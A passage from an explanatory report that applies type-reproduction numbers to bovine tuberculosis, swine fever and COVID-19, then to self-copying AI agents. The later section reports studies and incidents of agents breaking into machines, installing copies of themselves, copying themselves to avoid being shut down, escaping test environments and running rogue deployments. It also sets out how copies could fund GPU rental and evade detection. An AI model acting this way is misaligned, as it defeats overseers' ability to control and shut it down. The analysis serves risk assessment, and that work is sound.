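| Cattle and deer with k22 = 0.9, d2 = 3 × d1 | 81% of cattle | 41% of cattle and 23% of deer |

In all three cases the best programme now covers both types instead of one, but the savings differ greatly. For the original cattle and deer, vaccinating both species is 5 per cent cheaper than vaccinating cattle alone. For people and mosquitoes the saving is a third, the reverse of the result with proportional costs. In the last row, where deer can almost sustain the infection alone, protecting cattle alone costs 4.3 × d1 and deer alone 2.6 × d1, while protecting both costs 1.6 × d1. The theorem is therefore a fair guide when the required fraction is around 20 per cent but a poor one when it is around 80 per cent.

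Start-up costs, by contrast, favour vaccinating only one species. A deer programme needs its own baits, staff and permits before it can protect any animals. In the first row of the table, vaccinating both species would lose its advantage if these start-up costs exceeded 1.4 per cent of d1. In the last row, where the choice is between the mixture and deer alone, the mixture would still be cheaper even if starting a cattle programme cost nearly as much as d1.

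## Estimates from real epidemics

So far we have assumed that the veterinary service knows all four entries of K. In a real district it would have to estimate them, or count T directly from an outbreak.

T1 is difficult to count directly. With a complete record of which animal infected which, investigators could start at each infected cow, follow every branch as far as the next cow, and average the number of cows reached. Real records have gaps, because vets test cattle routinely but never test most wild animals. If a cow caught the infection from another cow through two untested deer, the investigators would probably record a new introduction. In the running example, counting only the infections that pass directly between cattle would give 0.5 instead of the true T1 of 1.3, and the service would conclude that it didn't need to act.

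Most researchers fit a transmission model to the available data, then use it to obtain the next-generation matrix K and calculate the type-reproduction number T. This is easier with few host types. *Potential for Rabies Control through Dog Vaccination in Wildlife-Abundant Communities of Tanzania* treats dogs as one type and combines cats and wild carnivores into a second. K then needs only four entries, because the number of infections that dogs catch from other animals affects how many dogs need vaccinating, but which species infect them does not.

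One can also test whether T exists without estimating the whole matrix. For sleeping sickness, which flies carry between people and animals, *Identifying Transmission Cycles at the Human-Animal Interface* derives the reproduction number that any chosen group of host species would have by itself. The formula needs the proportion infected in the flies and in each host species, and the share of bites each species receives, but no counts of animals or flies. It assumes that infection has settled at a steady level. The test for T applies the formula to all the hosts that a programme does not target.

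### Bovine tuberculosis in Great Britain

Bovine tuberculosis is a slow bacterial disease that passes between cattle and badgers. Brooks-Pollock and Wood (2015) estimated all four entries of K for it in *Eliminating bovine tuberculosis in cattle and badgers*. The disease was then costing the British government about £100 million a year, even though the government tests cattle and slaughters those that react.

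| Entry | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Cattle infected by one cow | 0.94 (0.75 to 0.99) |
| Cattle infected by one badger | 0.05 (0 to 0.12) |
| Badgers infected by one cow | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| Badgers infected by one badger | 0.1 to 0.99 |

The first two entries come from the Randomised Badger Culling Trial, a large field experiment in England. Donnelly and Nouvellet used its data to estimate that badgers directly caused 5.7 per cent of infections in cattle, and 52 per cent once onward spread among cattle was included. Dividing 52 by 5.7 gives an average cluster of about nine cattle for every cow that a badger infects, which means each infected cow infects 0.89 other cattle on average. Brooks-Pollock and Wood used the full joint distribution of the two estimates and got 0.94. Donnelly and Nouvellet's intervals were very wide, from 0.09 to 25 per cent for the direct share and from 9 to 100 per cent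 for the share including onward spread.

The evidence on badgers is less direct. During the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, vets tested fewer cattle for tuberculosis, and the proportion of badgers with the disease roughly doubled. Brooks-Pollock and Wood estimated that the removal of infected cattle had slowed by about 40 per cent, and looked for reproduction numbers that would produce the doubling. If each badger infected more than 1.5 other badgers, cattle testing would have had almost no effect on badgers. The most likely values were below 1 for infections between badgers and below 0.2 for infections from cattle to badgers.

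All these numbers describe the situation with test-and-slaughter in place, so a T calculated from them gives only the further reduction needed.

Several teams had already published reproduction numbers for cattle or badgers alone. Brooks-Pollock and Wood point out that these are type-reproduction numbers if the researchers did not account for the other species, because a cattle-only model counts infections that pass through badgers and back to cattle as spread among cattle. The cattle estimates were 1.01, 1.1 and, depending on herd size, 1.5 to 4.9. The badger estimates ranged from 1.03 to 1.35. If both type-reproduction numbers are finite and above 1 in the same district, neither species can sustain the infection alone.

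The paper then shows how such figures can mislead, with an example in which one cow infects 0.9 cattle, one badger infects 0.6 badgers and T for badgers is 2. It gives a T for cattle of 1.55, but the formula gives 0.9 + 0.14/0.4 = 1.25, so the required fraction for cattle is 20 per cent, not 35. The paper's argument still holds, because T is still higher for badgers, which infect fewer of their own kind, as in the cattle and deer example. Somebody who took T as a measure of which species spreads the disease most would therefore blame the wrong one.

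The next table gives T for cattle, calculated from the estimates in the paper, with each badger infecting 0.05 cattle. The last column is illustrative, with the cattle entry set to exactly 1 and both entries between the species set to 0.05.

| Badgers infected by one badger | 0.94 cattle and 0.05 badgers per cow | 0.94 cattle and 0.2 badgers per cow | Illustrative: 1 cow and 0.05 badgers per cow |
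|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 1.19 | 1.94 | 1.25 |
| 1 | none | none | none |

In the illustrative column, the required fraction for cattle is 5 per cent when one badger infects 0.95 others and 20 per cent when it infects 0.99. When it infects 1 other, no fraction is enough, because chains of infection among badgers no longer die out. R0 stays between 1.03 and 1.05 in all three cases. The published evidence is not precise enough to separate 0.95 from 0.99, so it is compatible with any T for cattle from just below 1 upwards, with no upper limit.

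Brooks-Pollock and Wood found that reducing badger-to-cow infections does more to control the disease than an equal reduction in cow-to-cow infections only when each badger infects on average more than 0.93 other badgers.

Progress would be slow in any case, because all the growth factors are close to 1. With 0.94 cattle infected per cow, cutting transmission among badgers from 0.6 to zero would shorten the time to eradication in cattle from 92 years to 64. In herds with many cases, one cow probably infects more than one other, and no amount of badger control could end the spread there. The model also leaves out the disturbance that culling causes among surviving badgers. If culling makes them move more, it may raise some entries of K while lowering others.

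### Woodchester Park, Kilkenny and south-west France

Genetic data can show which species infected which, while counts of infected animals usually cannot. *Combining genomics and epidemiology to analyse bi-directional transmission of Mycobacterium bovis* (Crispell, Benton and colleagues, 2019) compared bacterial genomes from cattle and badgers in and around Woodchester Park in south-west England. In the best-supported model, each bacterial lineage passed from badgers to cattle 0.045 times a year (interval 0.028 to 0.069) and from cattle to badgers 0.0044 times a year (0.0002 to 0.017). Badgers infected other badgers at least 2.7 times as often as they infected cattle.

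These are rates per lineage, not entries of K, so they do not give a value of T. Every chain from cow to cow through badgers needs an infection from cattle to badgers, and the interval for that rate spans a factor of about 80. If the true rate is close to zero, T for cattle is little more than the number of cattle that one cow infects directly. Cattle control could then bring T well below 1 without ending infections in cattle, since one of the main lineages appeared to persist among the badgers and would keep infecting cattle. All the sampled badgers came from inside the park, where the badger population is unusually dense, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

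*Inferring bovine tuberculosis transmission between cattle and badgers via the environment* (Chang, Hartemink and colleagues, 2023) used better data on both species. The data came from a badger vaccination trial in Kilkenny, Ireland, and included test records from 1,335 herds and 440 pairs of blood samples from badgers caught more than once. In the model, all infection passes through the environment, where the number of bacteria halves in about 178 days. On an isolated farm, one cow infects 0.49 cattle and one badger infects 0.59. The badger infects more because it stays infectious for about a year, while testing removes infected cattle after about 100 days. With n unvaccinated badgers for every 100 cattle, one cow infects 0.22 × n badgers and one badger infects 0.14 × n.

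Chang and colleagues calculate R0 but not T from this matrix, so the table adds T. The higher densities show how the formula behaves and were not measured in Kilkenny.

| Badgers per 100 cattle | Badgers infected by one badger | R0 | T for cattle | Cattle to protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.85 | none |
| 3 | 0.42 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.56 | 1.25 | 1.68 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1.41 | 2.68 | 63% |
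| 6 | 0.84 | 1.57 | 5.46 | 82% |
| 8 | 1.12 | 1.88 | undefined | impossible |

An increase of two or three badgers per 100 cattle changes the required programme from modest to very demanding. A single required fraction for a whole country would therefore be too low in some districts and higher than necessary in others.

The Irish team also estimated that the badger vaccine cut infections from badger to badger by 41 per cent but those from cow to badger by only 9 per cent. With three badgers per 100 cattle, T for badgers is 1.19, so a programme has to cut infections of badgers by 16 per cent. At the estimated effects, that would mean vaccinating 76 per cent of badgers. If the vaccine cut both routes by 41 per cent, 38 per cent coverage would be enough, and if it cut both by 9 per cent, even vaccinating every badger would not be enough. The intervals for vaccinated and unvaccinated badgers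 overlap on both routes, so the trial data are not enough to tell which of these is right.

Badger territories connect farms. In simulations with one infected cow brought into each herd in turn, an infected herd passed the disease to 1.21 neighbouring herds on average. Vaccinating all badgers lowered the average to 0.85, but 30 per cent of herds still infected more than one other.

*Analysis of a multi-type resurgence of Mycobacterium bovis in cattle and badgers* (Bouchez-Zacria, Ruette and colleagues, 2023) came closest to counting infections along a transmission tree. It covered 2,735 square kilometres of France where vets had found the disease on 141 farms and in 65 badgers between 2007 and 2019. Of the eleven strains present, only the two that spread widely had been found in badgers. The team fitted a model to these data, ran it 10,000 times and recorded which farm or badger group infected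 which. The host types here are farms and social groups of badgers, not individual animals, so T for farms gives the fraction of farms to protect.

The overall reproduction number fell from 1.34 in 2007–2011 to 0.60 in 2016–2019, as testing became stricter and trapping reduced the number of badgers. Transmission at the start varied widely from place to place. In the worst of 13 subareas, one farm infected 0.71 farms and 1.45 badger groups, and one badger group infected 0.64 farms and 0.41 badger groups. These figures give an R0 of 1.53, a T for farms of 2.28 and a T for badger groups of 3.61. Controlling farms alone would have required blocking 56 per cent of their infections, and controlling badger groups alone 72 per cent. Eight of the subareas had an R0 below 1 and needed no extra control.

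The French results also suggest why T is so hard to estimate from field data. An infected farm took a median of 0.73 years to infect another farm directly. It took 0.52 years to infect a badger group, which took another 2.41 years to infect a farm. Infection from farm to farm through badgers therefore takes about three years, and a two-year study would miss most of the infections that make T larger than the direct number. The balance between the two directions of transmission also changed. In the strain that was more common in the north, infections from farms to badger groups outnumbered those in the other direction by 7.5 to 1 in the first five years, but the two were about equal by the end. Bouchez-Zacria and colleagues warn that genetic studies that assume constant rates may be biased by the dates of their samples. One such study, in the same area, had found more transmission from badgers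 to cattle.

The estimates for the three countries differ most in the entries for transmission between species. One badger infects about 0.05 cattle in the British study and 0.59 in the Irish one. Part of the gap may arise because Chang and colleagues assume that animals stay on their own farm or territory. They acknowledge that their model may therefore attribute to badgers some infections that moving cattle caused.

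An error of this kind hardly changes T for cattle, which includes cattle infected either directly by other cattle or through badgers, but it can greatly change T for badgers. In the Irish matrix with three badgers per 100 cattle, T is 1.17 for cattle and 1.19 for badgers. Suppose one cow really infects 0.94 cattle directly and less of the infection passes through badgers, so that T for cattle is still 1.17. T for badgers then rises to 2.6, and the required cut in their infections rises from 16 to 62 per cent.

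### African swine fever in Romania

African swine fever is a viral disease of pigs and wild boar with no treatment. In *A multi-host mechanistic model of African swine fever emergence and control* (2026), Hayes, Vergne and colleagues analysed the disease's first wave in south-eastern Romania, from June to December 2018. Nearly every village household there keeps a few pigs, so the model treats each village as one farm. It divides the countryside into 25-square-kilometre hexagons, each with its own boar population. The team compared 256 versions of the model with weekly case reports.

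| Newly infected | From farms | From wild boar | From outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farms | 60% (27 to 83) | 27% (5 to 67) | 13% (2 to 27) |
| Wild boar populations | 39% (4 to 93) | 61% (7 to 96) | – |

The ranges are 95 per cent credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95 per cent probability if the model is right. Hayes and colleagues report neither a next-generation matrix nor a value of T, but their shares provide much of the information needed to calculate T. During steady growth, the number of newly infected boar populations multiplies by R0 in each generation, so if 61 per cent of them caught the virus from other boar, each infected boar population infects 0.61 × R0 others. Control of pigs alone can work only if this number is below 1, so R0 has to be below 1.64.

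The same reasoning gives T for farms. Excluding cases from outside, 69 per cent of farm infections come from farms and 31 per cent from boar. With an assumed R0 of 1.2, T is 1.48 and the required fraction is 32 per cent. With an R0 of 1.5, T is 4.2 and the required fraction is 76 per cent. These figures are rough because the shares cover a whole wave that rose and then faded, rather than a period of steady growth.

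The credible interval for the 61 per cent is so wide that it is uncertain whether T exists. If boar caught only 7 per cent of their infections from other boar, control of pigs could in principle work with an R0 as high as 13. If the share were 96 per cent, control of pigs would fail with any R0 above 1.04. Hayes and colleagues conclude that pigs and boar each sustained their own epidemic, and that control of one host alone is unlikely to eliminate the virus. Their average figures are consistent with that, but the intervals also allow for control of one host to be enough.

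The team then simulated stronger control measures, each in 500 runs paired with runs of the original epidemic. Two kinds of pig culling did best, one that removed infected herds faster and one that removed all the farms near an infected boar. The paper's table uses the labels "preventive" and "reactive" the opposite way round from its methods section. The median reductions were 97 and 73 farms, from a baseline of about 550. But the epidemic was smaller than its paired baseline in only 61 and 59 per cent of runs, compared with about 50 per cent expected for a measure with no effect. The interval for the better measure ran from 715 fewer infected farms to 558 more.

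Averaging over several well-fitting versions of the model narrowed the range to between 262 fewer and 51 more. That is somewhat stronger evidence that culling helps, though a small harmful effect is still possible. Neither result shows whether culling could have brought T below 1, since an outbreak can be a fifth smaller and still be growing. In the other two scenarios, the number of infected farms fell below its baseline in 53 per cent of runs with faster detection on farms and in 52 per cent with the removal of boar carcasses.

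### Japanese prefectures

Hosts can also be grouped by place. In *Application of the type and target reproduction numbers*, Kuniya (2026) uses both numbers and data on how people move to evaluate each Japanese prefecture's influence on the spread of disease. In such a calculation, T for one prefecture includes the infections that return to it through other prefectures.

An estimate for COVID-19 indicates when such a number would exist. *Multivariate epidemic count time series model* analyses the 1.7 million cases that Japan's 47 prefectures reported between January 2020 and November 2021, and attributes 82 per cent of infections to transmission within a prefecture and 18 per cent to transmission between prefectures.

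Suppose all 47 prefectures were alike and these shares held in each. If one prefecture eliminated every infection of its own residents, the other 46 would lose only the small part of their infections that came from it, and their joint growth factor would be 0.996 × R0. Controlling one prefecture could therefore stop the epidemic only if R0 were below 1.004. Real prefectures differ in size and traffic, so controlling a large hub would have more effect. But for most prefectures, T would be undefined unless measures elsewhere had already brought the epidemic close to its threshold.

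A ban on all travel between prefectures has a similar limit. During steady growth, the average case infects 0.82 × R0 people in its own prefecture, and in at least one prefecture the average is at least that high. If R0 is above 1.22, that prefecture can keep the epidemic going with its borders closed. The 82 per cent is an estimate from case counts, averaged over almost two years of changing restrictions, and the effect of a ban would depend on the share at the time.

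### From an uncertain T to a required fraction

The next table varies one uncertain quantity at a time and recalculates the required fraction.

| Control programme | What varies | Required fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Cattle in Great Britain | T, across published estimates (1.01 to 4.9) | 1% to 80% |
| Cattle in Kilkenny, 3 badgers per 100 cattle | Rate at which cattle infect badgers, across its interval | 0% to 34% |
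| Farms in the worst French subarea | R0, across its interval (1.19 to 1.90) | 27% to 73% |
| Pig farms in Romania, assuming R0 = 1.2 | Share of boar infections that come from boar, across its interval | 22% to impossible |

The French row assumes that all four entries rise and fall together, because the paper gives an interval for R0 but not for the entries. The real uncertainty is larger in every row because the other quantities are uncertain too. For example, the French team could barely estimate transmission between neighbouring badger groups, because changing it had little effect on how well their model fit the data.

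The mean of T would be a poor summary of such a range. Suppose one cow infects 0.94 cattle and 0.2 badgers, one badger infects 0.05 cattle, and the number of badgers that one badger infects is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 1. The median T for cattle is 1.04, which requires a 4 per cent cut in infections of cattle. The government would need a 12 per cent cut to be 75 per cent sure of stopping the spread, and a 48 per cent cut to be 95 per cent sure. The mean of T is infinite because T rises so steeply as the number of badgers that one badger infects approaches 1.

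It may be more useful to start with the cut a programme can achieve and work out how much transmission there could be among badgers before that cut would fail to stop the spread.

| Cut in infections of cattle | Highest number of badgers infected by one badger at which the spread stops |
|---|---|
| none | 0.833 |
| 10% | 0.942 |
| 25% | 0.975 |
| 50% | 0.991 |
| 90% | 0.999 |

The first 10 per cent extends the safe range by 0.109, but going from 25 to 90 per cent adds only 0.024. Reducing transmission among badgers by 2.5 per cent would add the same amount.

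## Where self-copying AI agents could run, and how well they copy themselves

An AI agent is a language model together with a program, the harness, that lets the model run commands on a computer. If an agent can start copies of itself, the copies can spread among computers as an infection spreads among cattle and badgers, and a next-generation matrix K can describe their growth. The entries of K are harder to estimate for AI agents than for bovine tuberculosis, because researchers have laboratory tests, a few incidents and much conjecture about agents, whereas for tuberculosis they had a large field trial and test records from more than a thousand herds.

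### What counts as a case

A case is a running copy of an agent that can start further copies without human help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) similarly defines self-replication as an agent installing a complete working replica of itself on other machines without supervision. The replica includes the agent's application code, software environment and model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run.

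A copy that runs but cannot produce another is like an animal that catches an infection and never passes it on, so counting it as a full case would overstate K. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of government tests, uses the term self-replication only for copying that nobody explicitly requested. That definition suits a study of what models are inclined to do, but K is calculated the same way when a criminal launches the first copy.

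Where the model runs matters much more. Some agents call a model that a company hosts, as users of Claude or GPT do. The harness is small and easy to copy, but every copy depends on the same company, which can cut them all off wherever they are. If the company blocks a given share of this use, every entry of K falls by that share, so the simple threshold of 1 - 1/R0 applies.

Other agents carry their own model weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take it back. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that criminals can run on their own machines instead of buying stolen access to a hosted model. Only the owner of the machine, or the company that supplies it, can switch off a copy of such an agent.

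A hosted agent can also install an open-weight model elsewhere. The new agent has different abilities from its parent, so the parent's success rate does not apply to it.

### Three host types

Capable models usually need a GPU, a chip that does many calculations in parallel, and an agent can get access to one in several ways. The host types here are based on who supplies the GPU, because the supplier decides what checks a new copy must pass.

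* **Type 1** is an account at a large cloud provider.
* **Type 2** is a GPU from a rental market, where smaller companies and private owners hire out machines by the hour.
* **Type 3** is any machine that the agent obtains through neither, because it broke in or because somebody lent the machine to it. This type ranges from company servers to television boxes, and includes an AI developer's own computers if an agent uses them without permission.

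A machine's type depends on how its infection began, as with the babies who were carriers from birth. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, rented four machines from three GPU companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and had an agent break into three of them. Because the agent broke into them, those three count as type 3, although the rental companies could have switched them off. A more detailed matrix would give such machines their own row.

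### What an entry of K means for an agent

The entry in row i and column j is the average number of working copies on type i that one copy on type j starts before it stops running. It is a product of three quantities:

k_ij = attempts per day aimed at type i × days that a copy on type j lasts × chance that an attempt at type i succeeds.

Whether an attempt to copy succeeds probably depends mostly on the kind of host it targets, since a rental company applies the same checks wherever a request comes from. If so, a full matrix for three kinds of host needs three success rates, three lifetimes and nine rates of attempts, or fifteen numbers in total.

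For rented machines, money limits the number of attempts. Air and colleagues put the price of an A100, a data-centre GPU that can run a model with 27 billion parameters, at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. If a copy pays $36 a day and earns $60, it has $24 a day left over. If each attempt costs one day's hire, whether or not it succeeds, the copy can make one every day and a half. A copy that lasts nine days makes six attempts, and if a third of them succeed, the entry is 2. If earnings fall by a fifth, to $48 a day, only $12 is left over and the entry falls to 1. If earnings fall below $36 a day, the copy cannot cover its own hire.

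### Skills that the UK AI Security Institute tested separately

RepliBench is the Institute's set of 20 tests of the skills an agent would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider. The Institute reports results for 11 of the tests, which cover obtaining model weights and computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. On these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

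No agent copied itself from start to finish in these tests. Each test covers one step in a simplified setting, and a real attempt has to complete every step. If there were four steps, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of success, an attempt would succeed about 13 per cent of the time. Some steps also proved harder than others. The UK AI Security Institute found that the five leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power and struggled to install a copy and keep it running. It considers success under real-world conditions unlikely for the models it tested.

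The scoring rule matters when RepliBench results are used in K. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten tries, so if the tries are independent, a 7 per cent chance on each is enough to pass 50 per cent. An agent that can try ten times unnoticed has that better than even chance of success, but if a provider closes its account after one suspicious request, its chance is only 7 per cent.

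### Complete copies in the laboratory

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a security research group, made the most detailed measurement of complete copying. In the main experiment, they gave an agent a single prompt to take control of a second machine and install a working copy of a model and its harness there. The second machine ran a web application with one deliberate weakness. They made more than 1,000 runs and counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

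| Agent | Weights it installed | Working copies, excluding refusals | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
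| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0 of 26 (0%) |

Only the Qwen agents copied themselves. Claude and GPT cannot access their own weights, so the team gave them a Qwen model to install. The last column applies to an unmodified model, but anyone who deliberately deploys an open-weight agent can train it not to refuse, and the third column is then more accurate.

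Copying was often harder than breaking in. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. Qwen3.5-122B took control in 64 per cent of the runs it did not refuse and copied itself successfully in 19 per cent. This agrees with the Institute's finding that agents do worse on the later steps.

The copies could also copy themselves, though less reliably. The team started new rounds from machines that an agent had set up. Again excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 10 of 114 runs at the second step and 6 of 94 at the third. In a stricter version, the agent also had to launch its successor against the next target, and Qwen3.5-122B managed this in 2 of 32 runs. With so few successes, the true rate could be from about 2 to 20 per cent. This version best fits the definition of a case. At a rate of 2 in 32, a copy would need more than 16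 attempts in its lifetime for the entry to exceed 1.

On the rented machines in four countries, Qwen3.6-27B completed three copies in a row in 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes each, with no human help after the first prompt. One successful chain shows that this is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

Speed would not be the limit on machines like these. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At 30 to 60 minutes per attempt, a copy could make 240 to 480 attempts in that time. Even a 6 per cent success rate would give about 15 to 30 new copies, assuming the agent never ran out of suitable targets. The team had told the agent which machine to attack, and they think the main bottleneck in practice is likely to be finding reachable, vulnerable machines with a large enough GPU. Nobody has measured how many such machines an agent could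 find in ten days, and the entry depends more on that number than on any percentage in the table.

*AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, in The Decoder, describes a simulator that Palisade also published. In it, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours with an unlimited supply of targets, which the researchers call an upper limit. Giving every copy one attempt each 45 minutes, with an 81 per cent chance of success, reproduces this figure, since 1.81 to the power of 16 is about 13,300. But the copies that Opus installed in the experiment ran Qwen. The same calculation gives about 16 copies with Qwen3.5-122B's success rate of 19 per cent, and about 100 with Qwen3.6-27B's rate of 33 per cent.

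Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He expected a company with even moderate monitoring to notice transfers of about 100 gigabytes. Air and colleagues accept that their targets lacked the defences of real systems, but point out that large transfers are routine in companies that work with AI.

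### Whether agents try

An agent that can copy itself still has to try. WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested 32 models, and 11 copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed." Air and colleagues cite the same study as finding that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts when it already had access to the target machine. They also cite a study by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when the service they were running came under pressure.

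In all these tests, the prompt or the situation gave the model a reason to copy itself. The UK AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts. If somebody instructs an agent to spread, its ability and opportunities determine how many attempts it makes. If nobody does, the rate of attempts could be close to zero, and every entry of K would then be close to zero too, however skilled the agent is.

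### Worms on company networks and home devices

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built one around an open-weight model and released it on an isolated test network. It used captured machines either to run the model or to reach further targets, so its operator paid nothing for computing. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the worm spread to an average of 20.4 of the network's 33 machines in fifteen seven-day runs, through as many as seven generations.

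These totals do not give an entry of K. An outbreak that starts from one case has one fewer new case than total cases, so the average number of new cases per case is always just under 1. With 20.4 new copies it is about 0.95, whether the worm is fast or slow. Estimating K would require counting the copies that each of the earliest copies started, before the worm began to run short of uninfected machines. Machines that only extend the worm's reach would also need their own type, because they depend on other machines to run the model.

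Zhou and Freeman (2026), researchers at Anthropic, looked at much cheaper hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. In their simplified tests, GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole copying process. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of 9 kinds of device, which is only one step of copying.

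Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and think that the number of copies of a self-copying agent on home devices might double every few days. According to the Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), the team had removed some security measures from the test network, and the tests did not demonstrate copying through commercial data centres. The forecast also depends on R0 exceeding 1, meaning that each infected device infects more than one other on average. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than Anthropic's warning suggests, and O'Reilly makes a similar point about Palisade's work, since malware has copied itself between computers for decades.

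### METR's analysis and the incidents of 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models work without supervision, analysed whether agents that had escaped human control could multiply. No agent copied itself in this analysis. METR (2024) found no decisive barrier to growth to thousands or millions of "human-equivalents", meaning enough agents to do the work of that many people. Its researchers had expected agents to struggle to get money and GPUs. But they concluded that agents with 5 per cent of the market in business email fraud would take hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that agents without legal standing could obtain GPUs in many ways.

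At the A100 prices above, every $100 million a year would pay for between 5,700 and 11,400 GPUs running continuously. The calculation shows how agents could fund rented copies, but it assumes that they win the market share and leaves out the rate at which providers would find and close their accounts. PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, says that METR thought it impractical for authorities to shut down hidden groups of agents, but gave lower priority to a specific test threshold for this threat than to tests of general autonomy.

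In February and March 2026, METR examined whether agents could run without permission inside the companies that make them, which it calls a rogue deployment. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. According to URIBurner's summary of the findings, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them robust against active attempts to shut them down. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR expects more robust ones to become substantially more plausible within months. In terms of K, METR judged lifetimes on type 3 to be short but likely to lengthen. Agents in a rogue deployment would not need to copy weights, since they could keep using the company's model for as long as the company let them.

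Agents have also reached machines they were not supposed to. Futurism reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, a preview version of Claude Mythos got out of its closed test environment, gained access to the internet and messaged a researcher's phone. Air and colleagues note that this involved no copying.

Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* mentions another incident earlier in 2026, in which OpenAI agents escaped their closed test environment, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and left notes for fellow agents. The incident is evidence that agents can reach other companies' machines and help one another there, but the article describes no copying, so the incident can't be used to estimate how often copying succeeds.

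### Which entries rest on evidence

Only the matrix entry from type 3 to type 3 has a success rate for complete copies, and that rate comes from weak targets.

| New copy runs on | Attempts per day | Chance of success | Lifetime of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud account (type 1) | Guess | Indirect: RepliBench tasks on buying computing and passing identity checks | Guess |
| Rented GPU (type 2) | Guess, limited by income and rental prices | Indirect: the same tasks | Guess |
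| Machine obtained otherwise (type 3) | Guess, limited by the number of suitable machines | 0 to 81% against weak test machines | Rough: ten days to detect ordinary intrusions |

The evidence for the entries that connect different types is weaker still. A copy on a stolen server would need money to rent a GPU, and a copy on a rented GPU would need to find a vulnerable server, but none of these studies measured how often an agent would switch from one method to the other. T1 for bovine tuberculosis depended heavily on the badger entry that researchers knew least about. For AI agents, the same may be true of the entries for type 3, because a programme that hardens only cloud accounts and rental markets would not change them.

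### Where the comparison with infections strains

Unlike an infected cow, a copy on a rented GPU stops when nobody pays the bill. A rich copy can also fund a hundred attempts elsewhere. Using K means assuming that cases are independent and that each produces a fixed average number of new cases, and neither assumption holds if copies share money. Copies on stolen computers don't need money, as the worm of Guan and colleagues showed, so the problem affects types 1 and 2 much more than type 3.

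Unlike viruses, agents can also choose where to go. An agent that fails to open a cloud account can try a rental market next. This displacement means that hardening one host type can raise the entries in other rows.

Copies of an AI agent resemble one another far more closely than infected animals do. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that copying a weight file gives a perfect copy, so there is no variation for Darwinian evolution to work on. A provider that learns to recognise the file can therefore recognise every copy. Recognising the file helps most with a model that its developer never released, because any copy outside the company is illegitimate. It helps much less with an open-weight model, since thousands of ordinary customers may be running an identical file.

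A shared fingerprint also means that a provider may remove all the copies at once. Suppose a provider has a 10 per cent chance each day of discovering any one copy, independently of the rest. Copies then last ten days on average, and the provider removes about ten of every 100 each day. If instead one discovery exposes every copy, and the daily chance of that discovery is also 10 per cent, the average lifetime is still ten days and K is the same. But after ten days there is a 65 per cent chance that the provider has removed every copy and a 35 per cent chance that it has removed none.

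An agent may improve while its weights stay the same. Digital Trends reports that in Anthropic's tests, copies of a small Qwen model read notes that earlier copies had left, and their success rate rose from 45 to 84 per cent by the fifth generation. If the same happened with complete copying, and each agent made two attempts in its lifetime, the entry in K would rise from 0.9, below the threshold of 1, to 1.68 by the fifth generation. Researchers who measured K at the beginning would conclude that the agent could not spread.

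## Whether hardening only cloud providers or only GPU rental markets would stop the spread

A company that supplies computing can make it harder for an agent to start a copy on its machines, or it can cut short the copies that start. Both measures have counterparts in disease control in cattle and deer. The type-reproduction number therefore gives the fraction of copying that cloud providers or rental markets would have to block if nothing else changed. But an agent that one company turns away can go to another, so copying elsewhere would probably increase.

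### What hardening consists of

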